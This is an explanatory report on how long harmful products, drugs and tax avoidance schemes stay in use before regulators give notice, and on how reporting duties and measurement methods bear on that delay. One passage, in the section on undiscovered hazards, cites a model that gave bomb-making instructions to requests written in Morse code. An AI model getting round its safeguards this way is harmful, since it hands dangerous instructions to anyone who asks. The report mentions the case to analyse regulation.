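# How long harmful products stay on the market before regulators give notice, and how reporting duties shorten the delay

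## The stages between launch and public notice

Companies can sell most household goods, and advisers can sell tax avoidance schemes, without first getting a regulator's approval. When a product or scheme turns out to be dangerous or abusive, the regulator announces a recall, publishes a warning, or puts the scheme on a list. Any such published act that names the product or scheme counts as public notice. The notice lag is the time from first sale or use to public notice. It can last months or years, while people keep buying and using the product.

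Lawmakers often try to shorten the delay by making firms report hazards to the regulator. Whether this works depends on which stages take up the most time. A firm can't report a fault it hasn't noticed, and a regulator that hears of a hazard a month earlier may still take a year to decide what to do about it.

### Six dates and five intervals

Six dates mark the way from launch to notice:

- t₀, first sale or use.
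- t₁, first harm: someone gets hurt or, with a tax scheme, the state first loses revenue.
- t₂, firm knowledge: the maker or seller holds information that suggests a hazard.
- t₃, report: the regulator receives a report about the product, usually from the firm.
- t₄, finding: the regulator concludes that the product is harmful or abusive.
- t₅, public notice.

The notice lag L is the sum of the gaps between neighbouring dates:

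L = t₅ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃) + (t₅ − t₄)

A hypothetical plug-in bottle warmer with a thermostat that sometimes sticks goes on sale on day 0. On day 210 a warmer boils over and scalds a parent, who calls the company's helpline on day 220. Helpline staff log the call as a spill. By day 300 four more customers have described water that wouldn't stop boiling, and an engineer finds the stuck thermostat in a returned unit. After managers and lawyers discuss the problem, the company reports it to the regulator on day 360. The regulator's engineers buy and test some warmers and conclude on day 510 that the product is a hazard. The regulator and the company then agree on the refund and the wording of the recall notice, which comes out on day 550.

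| Interval | Days for the warmer | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to harm | 210 | Mostly chance, plus whoever designed and tested the product |
| Harm to knowledge | 90 | Customers, who may not complain, and the firm, which may not look |
| Knowledge to report | 60 | The firm |
| Report to finding | 150 | The regulator |
| Finding to notice | 40 | The regulator, often together with the firm |
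| Notice lag | 550 | |

If a new law halved the company's knowledge-to-report interval from 60 days to 30, the lag would fall from 550 days to 520, or by about 5%. Even reporting on the day the company's engineer opened the returned unit would only reduce the lag to 490 days. Halving the regulator's 150 days would save 75 days. In general, cutting an interval by a fraction f shortens the lag by a fraction equal to f times that interval's share of the total.

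This arithmetic treats the intervals as independent, and they probably aren't. A company with half the time to report may send a less complete report, and if the regulator then needs 20 extra days of testing, the net saving is 10 days. However, late days matter more than early ones because more units are in homes by then. If the warmer sells a steady 100 units a day and nobody throws one away, a lag of L days produces 50 × L² unit-days of exposure before notice. That comes to about 15.1 million for a lag of 550 days and 13.5 million for 520. So a 5% cut in the lag reduces exposure by nearly 11%, which is still modest.

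The dates don't always fall in this order. A firm can find a fault before it hurts a customer. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) quotes a report in which BMW traces a recall to a brake disc that failed during driving at one of its own plants. The interval from harm to knowledge is then negative, but the intervals still add up to the total delay because the intermediate dates cancel. Public notice can also come before a definite finding. Under 2022 legislation, HMRC, the UK tax authority, may publish details of a suspected avoidance scheme while it still knows little about how the scheme works.

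Studies measure "time to recall" from different starting dates, so their figures may not be comparable. *Hazard severity and time to recall* (Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji, 2022) covers the whole delay, counting from first sale in 833 US toy recalls. *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* (Ni and Huang, 2018) counts from the first report of a suspected failure. Astvansh and colleagues count from the date a car maker says it became aware of the defect to the date it notifies the regulator of the recall. Their average of 282 days, over 2,120 US recalls, is therefore close to the time car makers take to report a defect once they know about it. Toyota averages 429 days by this measure, compared with 214 in an earlier study by Eilert and colleagues, which counted from the opening of a government investigation and used a different, much smaller sample of recalls.

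The choice of interval also changes how much a reporting duty appears likely to shorten the delay. If the firm's interval for the bottle warmer were 282 days instead of 60, the total lag would be 772 days, and halving that interval would save 141 days, or 18% of the lag.

### Why the firm usually knows first

Firms almost always know more about their products' risks than government does, according to *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), because they test their products, hear complaints from customers and workers, and understand what they make better than an outsider does. The paper adds that many large companies run internal tracking systems in which a risk shows up long before a regulator could learn of it. A regulator can do its own research, but it has to start from scratch. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to show that cigarette makers added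 nicotine, its laboratory repeated its tests hundreds of times without a useful result, and the agency got better information from inside the industry. A regulator can also question a firm, but it has to know what to ask, and firms rarely volunteer more than they are asked for.

The car data lend this some support. Astvansh and colleagues searched 1.6 million complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, for any that described a recalled defect before the date the maker gave for learning of it. They found such a complaint for 21 of the 2,120 recalls (1%), or 109 (5%) if every doubtful match is counted. The true share could be higher, because complaints are only one way a regulator might hear of a defect. But a complaint on file doesn't mean that the regulator had established a defect. In one of the 21 cases, the owner of a Mazda6 wrote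 to NHTSA about loose door-latch screws 23 months before the date on which Mazda says it became aware of them.

A firm that is the first to learn of a hazard may not report it. Silence is easy, as Coglianese and colleagues point out, since it usually means doing nothing. They argue that a whole industry has an interest in staying silent, because whatever one company reveals can help the regulator justify stricter rules for everyone, although a company that can control the risk more cheaply than its rivals may gain by disclosing it. They are discussing the information regulators need to write rules, however. When the fault is in a single product, the motive for silence is simpler, because the firm that reports the fault pays for the recall. In *Before It's Too Late*, Mao, Dong and Lee model a profit-maximising manufacturer that chooses how hard to investigate a defect and when to recall the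 product, so delay can be a business decision rather than an oversight.

A firm may also prefer not to know something if knowing it would bring pressure to make costly changes, as Coglianese and colleagues observe. This is a problem for any duty that begins when the firm knows something.

### Which interval each duty acts on

**Disclosure at launch** requires the seller to describe a product to the regulator when first offering it, before any harm is known. The UK's rules for tax schemes work this way. According to HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*, the promoter (the person or firm that designs or markets the scheme) normally has five days from making a scheme available to send in the details. The regulator therefore receives the report almost at t₀, without waiting through the launch-to-harm, harm-to-knowledge and knowledge-to-report intervals.

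This disclosure duty suits tax schemes because the promoter knows from the start what the scheme is for, and an official can see the problem on paper. It would do little for the bottle warmer. The regulator would receive a description of a heating element and a thermostat on day 5, 355 days sooner than in the story above, but with no mention of sticking. The duty also needs a definition of what sellers must disclose, and products can fall outside it. HMRC's *AHP3400*, a page of guidance on finding avoidance, warns that a scheme has to be disclosed only if it matches one of the legal descriptions called hallmarks, so some avoidance lawfully goes undisclosed.

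**A knowledge-triggered duty** starts when the firm holds information that suggests a hazard, and affects the knowledge-to-report interval. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces the standard example, which *16 CFR Part 1115* applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers. Each of these firms can learn of a hazard at a different time. A firm must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product is reportable. If the information isn't clear, the firm may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 days. If the warmer's maker had kept to those limits, it would have reported on day 311 instead of day 360, and the lag would have been 501 days.

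The rule also covers firms that would rather not investigate. According to the text in LegalFix's *Section 1115.14*, once the 10 days are up, the CPSC treats the firm as having received everything that a reasonable, diligent investigation would have found. This gives firms some reason to shorten the harm-to-knowledge interval too, but only after a first piece of information has reached them.

**An event-triggered duty** requires a firm to report each death, injury, malfunction or other defined event, whatever the firm thinks caused it. A US rule on small parts (CustomsMobile, *§ 1117.4*) gives a firm 24 hours to report once it has information that a child choked on an item such as a marble or toy part and died, was seriously injured, stopped breathing or needed medical treatment. The EU AI Act imposes this type of duty for serious incidents. According to *A pragmatic classification framework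 for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the duty applies to both providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but only to providers of the largest general-purpose models.

This kind of duty removes the firm's judgement about whether a hazard exists, so it can shorten the harm-to-knowledge interval as well as the knowledge-to-report interval. If scalds were reportable events, the warmer's maker would have had to report on day 221, the day after the phone call. The lag would fall to 411 days if the regulator then worked just as fast. It would probably work more slowly, because it would have a report of one unexplained scald among many others instead of an engineer's account of a stuck thermostat.

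**A whistleblower channel** is a legal route by which an insider can report to the regulator, with protection from retaliation and sometimes a reward. It can shorten the knowledge-to-report interval when the firm keeps quiet. The warmer's engineer could have used one on day 301 and saved 59 days. The more reluctant the firm is to report, the more time the channel saves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some general reporting systems also accept anonymised or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward.

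None of these instruments directly shortens the regulator's own work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting AI incident reports does not in itself reduce risk, because someone still has to work out what happened and why. Researchers know little about how long such investigations take or what determines their length. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) attribute this to a lack of data, and have assembled a record of every defect investigation that NHTSA opened and closed against 187 manufacturers between 2009 and 2021. Giving the firm a fair hearing can take more time after a finding. Before HMRC publishes a promoter's name, for example, it must let the promoter argue against publication and fully consider those arguments.

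### Notice and removal

Public notice ends the notice lag, but it doesn't remove the product from people's homes. The *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives a correction rate of 65% for 865 CPSC cases closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. The correction rate is the share of recalled units that firms have repaired, replaced or refunded, and it includes stock still in warehouses and shops, which is much easier to get back. Kids In Danger, which campaigns for the safety of children's products, gives a separate rate for units held by consumers in its *Recall Reality Report* (2024). Of the 96 company reports it requested, it obtained 34 with enough data. Firms had corrected 46% of all units on average, but only 22% of those held by consumers. If the bottle warmer sold 55,000 units to households before its recall and had the same 22% rate, about 43,000 of them would go uncorrected.

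Not all of those would still be in use. The US Government Accountability Office notes in its review *Consumer Product Safety Commission* that owners may throw a cheap product away instead of claiming a refund, which the correction rate does not count. Others read the notice and keep using the product. CPSC says in a report to Congress on recall notices that consumers may do this, sometimes more carefully, if they think the risk is low. The correction rate can therefore be low even when the notice reached nearly everyone.

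Notice and removal are even more clearly separate for tax schemes. After a disclosure, HMRC can give the scheme a reference number, which clients who use the scheme must report, usually on their tax returns. A reference number doesn't mean that HMRC has approved or banned the scheme. The US Internal Revenue Service similarly publishes "listed transactions", which are schemes it has identified as tax avoidance and that users must disclose. In both countries, taxpayers can keep using a scheme after it has been numbered or listed and dispute the tax later.

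### Hazards that nobody has found yet

AI models add a difficulty at the start of this sequence, because a developer can release a model with a capability that nobody has found yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after deployment, and gives the example of a system that explained how to build bombs to anyone who asked in Morse code. It adds that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model may fail.

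The bottle warmer's fault was also present from day 0 without anyone knowing, but a bad thermostat eventually scalds customers, and they complain. Someone who gets bomb instructions from a model has no reason to complain, because he got what he wanted. Until the developer discovers that the model can give such instructions, it can't disclose the capability at launch, a duty to report known hazards isn't triggered, and its staff have nothing to tell a regulator. A duty triggered by an event can still work, but only if someone gets hurt and someone else connects the injury to the model.

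## How to measure the delay from records

The hypothetical bottle warmer had all six dates, but real records usually have only two or three, and they often leave out products that nobody has noticed yet. To measure the notice lag, a researcher fixes the start and end dates, chooses a sample, records the products not yet noticed, estimates how the lags are distributed, and weights the result by how many people were exposed. Choosing the sample needs the most care, because a bad sample can make the delay look several times shorter or longer than it is.

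### Fixing the dates

The start date depends on which stages the study covers. The end date is harder to fix, because products leave the market for many reasons. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs removed from the US market between 1955 and 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew 78 of them, and manufacturers stopped selling the other 88. One company dropped thiopental because US prisons used it in executions. Others dropped pirprofen and sitaxentan because the drugs damaged the liver, and often a manufacturer gave no exact reason. A researcher who counts only FDA withdrawals will therefore miss the two liver-damaging drugs, but counting every removal would include thiopental. Since public notice means an act by the regulator, a voluntary removal should count only if the regulator also published something about the hazard. A regulator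 may also publish a warning years before it withdraws a product, so the researcher has to decide which act ends the delay, preferably before looking at the data.

### Right truncation

Suppose the regulator gives notice of half of all harmful products one year after launch and the other half after six years, so the true mean lag is 3.5 years. Firms launch 20 harmful products a year, spread evenly. A researcher takes the regulator's list of notices and keeps only products launched in the last four years. Firms launched 80 harmful products in that time, but only 30 are on the list, all with a lag of one year. Another 10 will also have a one-year lag but were launched less than a year ago. The remaining 40 will take six years, so none of them can be on the list yet. The researcher therefore reports a mean lag of one year.

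This error is called right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) defines right-truncated data as data that include only cases whose event happened by a cut-off date. Its example is a set of COVID-19 deaths up to 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 31 March would be included only if they died within five days, so the time from symptoms to death looks shorter than it is.

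Including older launches reduces the error, but slowly. The mean rises to 2.5 years if the researcher keeps products launched in the last ten years, and to 3.1 with twenty years. The sample also creates a false trend. Among products with a notice, those launched more than six years ago have a mean lag of 3.5 years and newer ones have a mean of 1 year, so a chart by launch year shows the delay falling sharply when nothing has changed. A reporting duty that took effect six years ago would appear to have caused the fall.

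The same thing can happen with real records. The FDA grants "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious conditions on early evidence, and companies must then confirm the benefit to get traditional approval. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) found that the median time to convert to traditional approval was 3.2 years for all drugs that had converted by the end of 2021, but 2.3 years for those in the last decade. The paper warns that the 2.3-year figure will change as more of the recent drugs convert.

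*Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) measured how large the error from ignoring truncation can get. In one set of simulations, the true mean time from first dose to reaction was 20 units. Ignoring truncation gave a rate that corresponds to a mean of about 8, even though 80% of reactions would happen within the longest period observed. The paper also examined 64 French patients who developed lymphoma after taking anti-TNF drugs, which doctors prescribe for rheumatoid arthritis and similar diseases. Correcting for truncation changed the estimated mean time to lymphoma by at least 58 weeks, depending on the statistical model.

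If a list of notices is all that exists, a researcher can partly correct it by working backwards from the longest lag. Seaman and colleagues give the formula

F̂(t) = ∏ (1 − Dⱼ / Mⱼ), multiplied over every lag j longer than t.

Here Dⱼ is the number of products with a lag of exactly j, and Mⱼ is the number with a lag of j or less, counting only products launched at least j years ago. F̂(t) estimates the share of lags that are t or shorter. In the example, a list going back twenty years has 280 products with notices that were launched at least six years ago, 140 of them with a lag of six years. F̂(1) is therefore 1 − 140/280 = 0.5, so the estimate correctly puts half the lags at one year and half at six.

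The correction can't fix the four-year list, because no product on it is old enough to have had a six-year delay. Seaman and colleagues show that such data can't tell us what share of delays is longer than the longest one the data could include. Fitting a smooth curve only hides the problem, because a good fit to the short delays doesn't show that the curve is right for longer ones.

### Firms penalised for reporting late

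Samples of penalised firms, by contrast, overstate the average delay because regulators penalise firms for reporting late. Suppose 100 firms discover hazards, and 90 report them after 5 days and 10 after 500. The mean delay between discovery and report is 54.5 days. If the regulator fines five of the slow firms and a researcher averages only those cases, the result is 500 days.

A sample of penalty cases has selection bias, and adding more cases won't reduce it. Such cases can show that long delays happen and how firms explain them, but not how common those delays are or what a typical firm does. They also leave out firms that concealed a hazard the regulator never discovered, and those delays may be even longer.

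### Following every product from launch

A launch cohort avoids both errors. The researcher lists every product launched in a given period, harmful or not, and follows each one until its public notice or the end of the study. A product with no notice stays in the data as a "censored" case, meaning its lag, if it ever has one, is longer than the time observed.

The usual way to handle censored cases is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain for cancer patients. The estimate gives the probability that a product is still without a notice at time t:

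Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ), multiplied over every time tⱼ up to t at which a notice occurs.

At each time tⱼ, dⱼ is the number of products regulators give notice about, and nⱼ is the number still under observation just before then. A product counts in nⱼ only for as long as the researcher has followed it.

Suppose a register lists 300 products, of which 100 were launched eight years ago, 100 four years ago and 100 six months ago. In each group 20 products are harmful, and half of those come to notice after one year and the other half after six years.

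| Years since launch | Under observation (n) | Noticed (d) | 1 − d/n | Ŝ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 90 | 10 | 0.889 | 0.800 |

The six-month-old products haven't reached year 1, so only 200 products count there. At year 6, only the oldest group counts, minus the 10 products already noticed. An estimated 10% of all products are noticed by year 1 and 20% by year 6. The mean lag among products noticed within eight years is therefore (0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 6) / 0.20 = 3.5 years, which is correct. A researcher who used only the 30 notices would have estimated a mean of 2.7 years and put the share of products noticed at 10%.

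The curve levels off at 0.8 because most products are harmless. It never falls to 0.5, so there is no median lag for the whole cohort, and the best summary is the share of products that have received a notice by a certain age. The curve also doesn't show whether a product without a notice is harmless or is harmful but hasn't been caught.

Kaplan-Meier estimates assume that censoring is "noninformative", which Clark and colleagues explain as cases that drop out being as likely to have the event later as those that stay. Discontinued drugs may not meet this assumption. Bindel and Seifert note that side effects can contribute to what looks like a business decision, so some discontinued drugs were probably closer to a safety notice than the drugs that stayed on sale. One check is to run the estimate twice, counting every unexplained exit first as a notice and then as a product that would never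 have had one. If the two results are close, the unexplained exits have little effect on the estimate.

A launch cohort also needs a register of launches. Medicines have one because the regulator approves each of them, and researchers can build similar cohorts of medical devices. Household goods usually have no such register, so a list of recalls with the backwards correction may be the best option for them.

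### Weighting by exposure

An unweighted average lag counts a product with a thousand users the same as one with a million. Suppose product A sells 1,000 units over six years before its notice, and product B sells 1,000,000 over one year. The unweighted mean lag is 3.5 years. The mean weighted by units sold, Σ NᵢLᵢ / Σ Nᵢ, is about 1 year, where Nᵢ is units sold before notice and Lᵢ is the lag.

Total exposure before notice is more useful than either average for judging a reporting duty. With steady sales and no units thrown away, exposure is NᵢLᵢ/2, or 3,000 unit-years for A and 500,000 for B. Cutting A's lag by three years avoids 2,250 unit-years, while cutting B's by one month avoids about 80,000. A researcher who looked only at lags would prefer the duty that speeds up A. Where hazards differ in severity, the weights should reflect that too.

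Exposure also affects the lag, because a product with more users produces more injuries for someone to notice. Bindel and Seifert point out that finding widely used drugs among those removed doesn't prove they were more toxic, since more people had taken them. One way to allow for this is to replace calendar time in the Kaplan-Meier estimate with cumulative unit-years. The curve then shows how much use preceded a notice, which makes it easier to compare a slow-selling product with a popular one.

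### Two studies of medicines

Downing and colleagues published a launch cohort in JAMA in 2017. They followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up to the end of February 2017, as reported in HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics*. They counted 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and 59 FDA safety communications. These affected 71 drugs, or 32%, according to The Hospitalist. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, with the middle half of cases between 2.5 and 6 years (Healio, 2017). By ten years after approval, 30.8% of the drugs had been affected (95% confidence interval 25.1% to 37.5%).

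The median of 4.2 years covers only the 71 affected drugs. It is probably a little low, because drugs approved in late 2010 had only about six years of follow-up and a quarter of first events came after six years. The share of drugs affected by year ten is better for comparison with other cohorts. Nearly all the events were warnings, though, and doctors can reasonably keep prescribing a drug with a boxed warning. The lag also covers the whole time from approval to notice, so it can't show whether the FDA learned of the problems late or acted on them slowly.

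Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, split the delay at the first published report of the adverse reaction. They searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals for prescription medicines withdrawn anywhere in the world because of adverse reactions, then looked for the first published report of each reaction. Nearly all the withdrawals took place between 1953 and 2013.

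| Interval | Median years, all 462 (middle half) | Median years, launched after 1960 (middle half) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The medians for the two stages don't add up to the median for the whole delay (8 + 6 is 14, not 18). Means would add up, so a study meant to show each stage's share of the delay should give means as well.

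The study started from withdrawals and worked backward, so its data are right-truncated. Onakpoya and colleagues found that newer drugs had shorter gaps between launch and first reported reaction, which they think is largely due to better monitoring and reporting. That may be true, but the sampling alone would produce the same trend. A drug launched in 2003 could enter the sample only if someone reported a reaction and a country withdrew the drug within about ten years, while a drug launched in 1960 had more than fifty. When they restricted their data to 1990–2009 to match a Canadian study, the median time from launch to withdrawal was 3 years. If that window covers launches as well as withdrawals, it excludes any lag over 20 years, and we can infer little about regulators from the drop from 18 years to 3.

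Some of the six-year delay between report and withdrawal was also unavoidable. Onakpoya and colleagues knew which drugs had been withdrawn and could search for the earliest sign of harm. A regulator at the time would have seen similar reports about many drugs that it never had reason to withdraw. For 71% of the withdrawn products, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which describe individual patients and rarely establish whether the drug caused the harm.

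A narrower sample reduces this problem, though it still contains only withdrawn drugs. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. Other samples give quite different figures. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, for example, cites a median of about one year from first report to withdrawal.

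Later studies covered other drugs and defined the event differently, so none of them directly replicates Downing's study. In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022) followed 214 drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018. By the end of 2019, 31 of them (14.5%) had a severe event, meaning a boxed warning, suspension or safety withdrawal, on average 4.0 years after approval. In 23 of the 31 cases, the FDA had only strengthened a boxed warning that was there from the start. The newest drugs had been on sale for about a year, so the average is likely to rise with longer follow-up.

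Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found a much shorter median of 2.2 years. They followed 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, and 36 had some safety action by April 2025. But they also counted ordinary new label warnings, which 33 of the drugs received, while only 6 got a new boxed warning, so the shorter median doesn't show that the FDA has become faster. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier JAMA study that followed drugs for up to 25 years and found that half of new boxed warnings came within 7 years of launch.

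### Isolating the effect of a new duty

A reporting duty can change which products the regulator notices as well as when it notices them. Suppose firms launch 80 harmful products. Without the duty, the regulator notices 40 after two years and never notices the other 40. With the duty, it notices the first 40 after one year and the other 40 after four. The mean lag among noticed products rises from 2 years to 2.5, even though the regulator notices every harmful product sooner.

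A launch cohort gives a better picture. The share of products that had received a notice by year 1 rises from zero to 4%, and the share by year 4 rises from 4% to 8%. But firms might instead have started to launch more harmful products, which the curve alone can't rule out. Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told The Hospitalist that FDA safety communications are a sign that the agency is monitoring new drugs well. On that reading, a rise in notices is good news, but a reader who assumes monitoring hasn't changed would think drugs are getting worse.

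Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. They suggest that active monitoring may help to find harm. It probably does, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of the drugs it already had doubts about.

**A before-and-after comparison** can show whether notices came sooner after the duty took effect, but not whether the duty was the reason. The regulator may have hired more engineers that year, or customers may have started to post complaints online. Right truncation also makes the later group look faster, because its slow cases are still missing from the records. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* reports how long children's cancer drugs took to win approval in Japan after US approval. Among drugs that Japan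 did approve, the median wait fell from 48.9 months before 2017 to 21.1 months afterwards. When the analysis included drugs still waiting for approval, the curve for the later group went flat after about 24 months, which suggests that many of those drugs may never reach Japan.

The remedy is to follow both groups for the same length of time. For example, a study can wait until the newest product is two years old, then compare the share of each group that received a notice within two years of launch. Products already on sale when the duty begins need to be analyzed separately, because firms may report a backlog of old hazards in the first few months. Those reports would add many long delays to the records just as the law starts to work.

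**A comparison with an unaffected group** can rule out some other explanations. Suppose the share of products that receive a notice within two years rises from 4% to 9% where the duty applies, and from 4% to 6% for similar products that it doesn't cover. The estimated effect is the extra rise of 3 percentage points. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as online complaints, but it assumes that both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption fails if the regulator moves staff onto the covered products, which slows down notices for the rest and makes the duty look more effective than it is. It also fails if a firm that sells both kinds starts reporting hazards in both, which makes the duty look less effective. Even if the assumption holds, the 3 points could include both faster notices and notices for hazards that would otherwise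 never have come to light.

To separate those two effects, the researcher needs a set of hazards identified without relying on the reporting duty. One option is to follow the same product in several countries with different rules. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden first withdrew it in 1974, and other countries acted later or kept it on sale with a changed label, according to the 2015 study by Onakpoya and colleagues. Differences in the drug can't explain why countries responded differently, though differences in patients or in how doctors used it might. The countries also aren't independent of each other, because a regulator can act on another country's notice without any report from its own firms.

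## Disclosing tax schemes when they are first offered

Without a disclosure duty, a tax authority learns of most avoidance schemes from the tax returns of people who have already used them. The UK and the US both require promoters to report schemes sooner. Audits of both systems show how much time this can save and where delays remain.

### Why tax authorities find out late

The UK tax year runs from 6 April to 5 April, and online returns are due by the following 31 January. Someone who used a scheme on 6 April 2011 therefore had almost 22 months to report the result, and someone who used it on the last day of that tax year had almost 10.

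Even then, the return may reveal little about the scheme. Devereux, Freedman and Vella (2012), in *The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes Regime*, quote the UK tax authority's explanation that taxpayers generally don't have to explain an entry unless the authority opens an enquiry. The authority can open enquiries into returns but generally not into schemes, so its officials have to select a return that used the scheme before they can ask about it.

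*Overcoming Overdisclosure* (Blank, 2009) describes a simplified version of a shelter that large US companies used in the late 1990s. A company with a taxable gain of $50 million sets up a subsidiary, gives it $51 million in cash and makes it responsible for $50 million of healthcare claims. The subsidiary is therefore worth $1 million, and the company sells it for that price. For tax purposes, the company says the shares cost it $51 million, so it claims a loss of $50 million, which cancels the gain. It hasn't really lost anything, because it got rid of $50 million of debts along with the cash.

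On the tax return, all this appears as a single loss, listed among the company's many sales of shares, bonds and property. A large company's return can also be very long. General Electric's for 2006 was equivalent to over 24,000 pages. In Blank's example, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uncovers the facts only in an audit several years later, after hundreds of other taxpayers have used the same shelter.

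### How long US shelters were on sale

The IRS's *Listed Transactions*, a guide for its examiners, reproduces a 2001 notice with the date the agency listed each of 16 kinds of tax shelter. The notice doesn't include the dates when promoters first sold them, so the start of each delay has to come from other sources and is often approximate.

The best-known example is Son of BOSS, which the IRS listed on 11 August 2000 in Notice 2000-44. The shelter inflates an investor's "basis" in a partnership, meaning the amount the investor is treated as having put in. An investor might buy a financial option for $10 million and sell a nearly matching one for $9.9 million, for a net cost of $100,000. The investor puts both into a partnership, counts the $10 million as an investment and ignores the obligation created by the option sold. When the investor later gives up the partnership interest for about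 $100,000, the investor reports a tax loss of $9.9 million.

According to Blank, major accounting firms marketed one version, called COBRA, in the late 1990s. The notice lag was about eight months if they first sold it in December 1999, and more than two and a half years if they started in January 1998. Companies were using the shelter with the healthcare claims by 1999, and the IRS listed it on 18 January 2001, a lag of at least a year.

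The end date is also a problem for older shelters, because the IRS had already warned about many of them before it published its first list on 28 February 2000. One entry on the list covers companies that deducted pension contributions before employees had earned the pay they were based on. The IRS had published a ruling against this in 1990, so using the listing date would add more than nine years to the lag. Another entry covers deals in which a company claimed to lease a large asset, such as a sewer system, and immediately leased it back to the owner. The IRS ruled against those in 1999. In both cases the first published ruling is the better end date.

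These examples can't give an average delay. Son of BOSS is famous because so many people used it, and it may have had so many users because the IRS was slow to act. An average would require a first-sale date for every kind of transaction on the list, which had 36 by 2010, according to GAO's *Abusive Tax Avoidance Transactions* (2011). Promoters' sales records and court files are probably the best places to look for those dates.

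### How the UK regime works

The UK introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime in 2004. A promoter must disclose a scheme if it might be expected to give someone a tax advantage, that advantage is one of its main benefits, and the scheme matches at least one hallmark.

The hallmarks filter out ordinary tax planning. Devereux and colleagues give the example of a husband who transfers assets to his wife so she can use her own capital gains allowance. A tax advantage is a main benefit of the transfer, but Parliament deliberately allows it and HMRC does not need to know about it. The hallmarks cover how a scheme is sold as well as what it does. Examples include a promoter who wants to keep the scheme secret from competitors or from HMRC, a scheme that could command a premium fee, a standardised tax product and a scheme that generates losses. A hallmark based on secrecy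 or fees can catch a scheme that no official has thought of yet.

Once a scheme meets the test, disclosure follows a fixed sequence:

1. The promoter sends HMRC an explanation of the scheme within five days of a trigger, such as making it available to clients. The user has to do this instead if the promoter is abroad, if legal privilege prevents the promoter from giving the details, or if the user designed the scheme in-house.
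2. HMRC gives the scheme a reference number, which the promoter passes on to clients for their tax returns.
3. Every quarter, the promoter sends HMRC a list of the clients who received the number.
4. HMRC decides whether to accept the scheme, challenge its users or advise ministers to change the law.

Parliament added the client lists in 2010, after HMRC estimated that up to 40% of scheme users in 2007 failed to report the scheme's reference number. The lists also save time. If a client bought a scheme in May 2011, HMRC could learn the client's name that summer instead of waiting for a tax return due in January 2013.

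If a disclosed scheme relies on a real gap in the law, ministers can announce that they will close the gap and apply the new law from the date of the announcement. The announcement gives public notice and removes the reason to buy the scheme.

### What happened after disclosure

The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012), an audit of HMRC's work against marketed schemes, gives dates for four schemes that promoters disclosed.

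| Scheme | Disclosed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial losses from a property business | 5 March 2012 | Ministers announced a change in the law on 13 March 2012 |
| Contractors paid through loans from an offshore employer | July 2011 | HMRC published a warning in August 2011 and received a list of employees in May 2012 |
| Workers paid through service companies | April 2009 | HMRC began to investigate a sample of users in 2010 and was still preparing a settlement offer in 2012 |
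| Employee benefit trust | July 2007 | HMRC decided to investigate in September 2008, began to prepare for court in February 2011 and expected a hearing in 2013 |

The National Audit Office chose the property scheme to show how promptly HMRC could act, so the eight days it took aren't typical. They also cover only the time from report to public notice. HMRC estimated that tens of millions of pounds of tax were at risk from people who had used the scheme before HMRC found out about it. The full notice lag was therefore longer than eight days, though the audit doesn't give the total.

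The offshore loan scheme is better evidence that disclosure saves time. It ran in the tax year that began in April 2011, and users' returns weren't due until January 2013. HMRC published its warning about this type of scheme 17 months before that deadline. Without the disclosure, HMRC might not have learned of the scheme until the returns came in.

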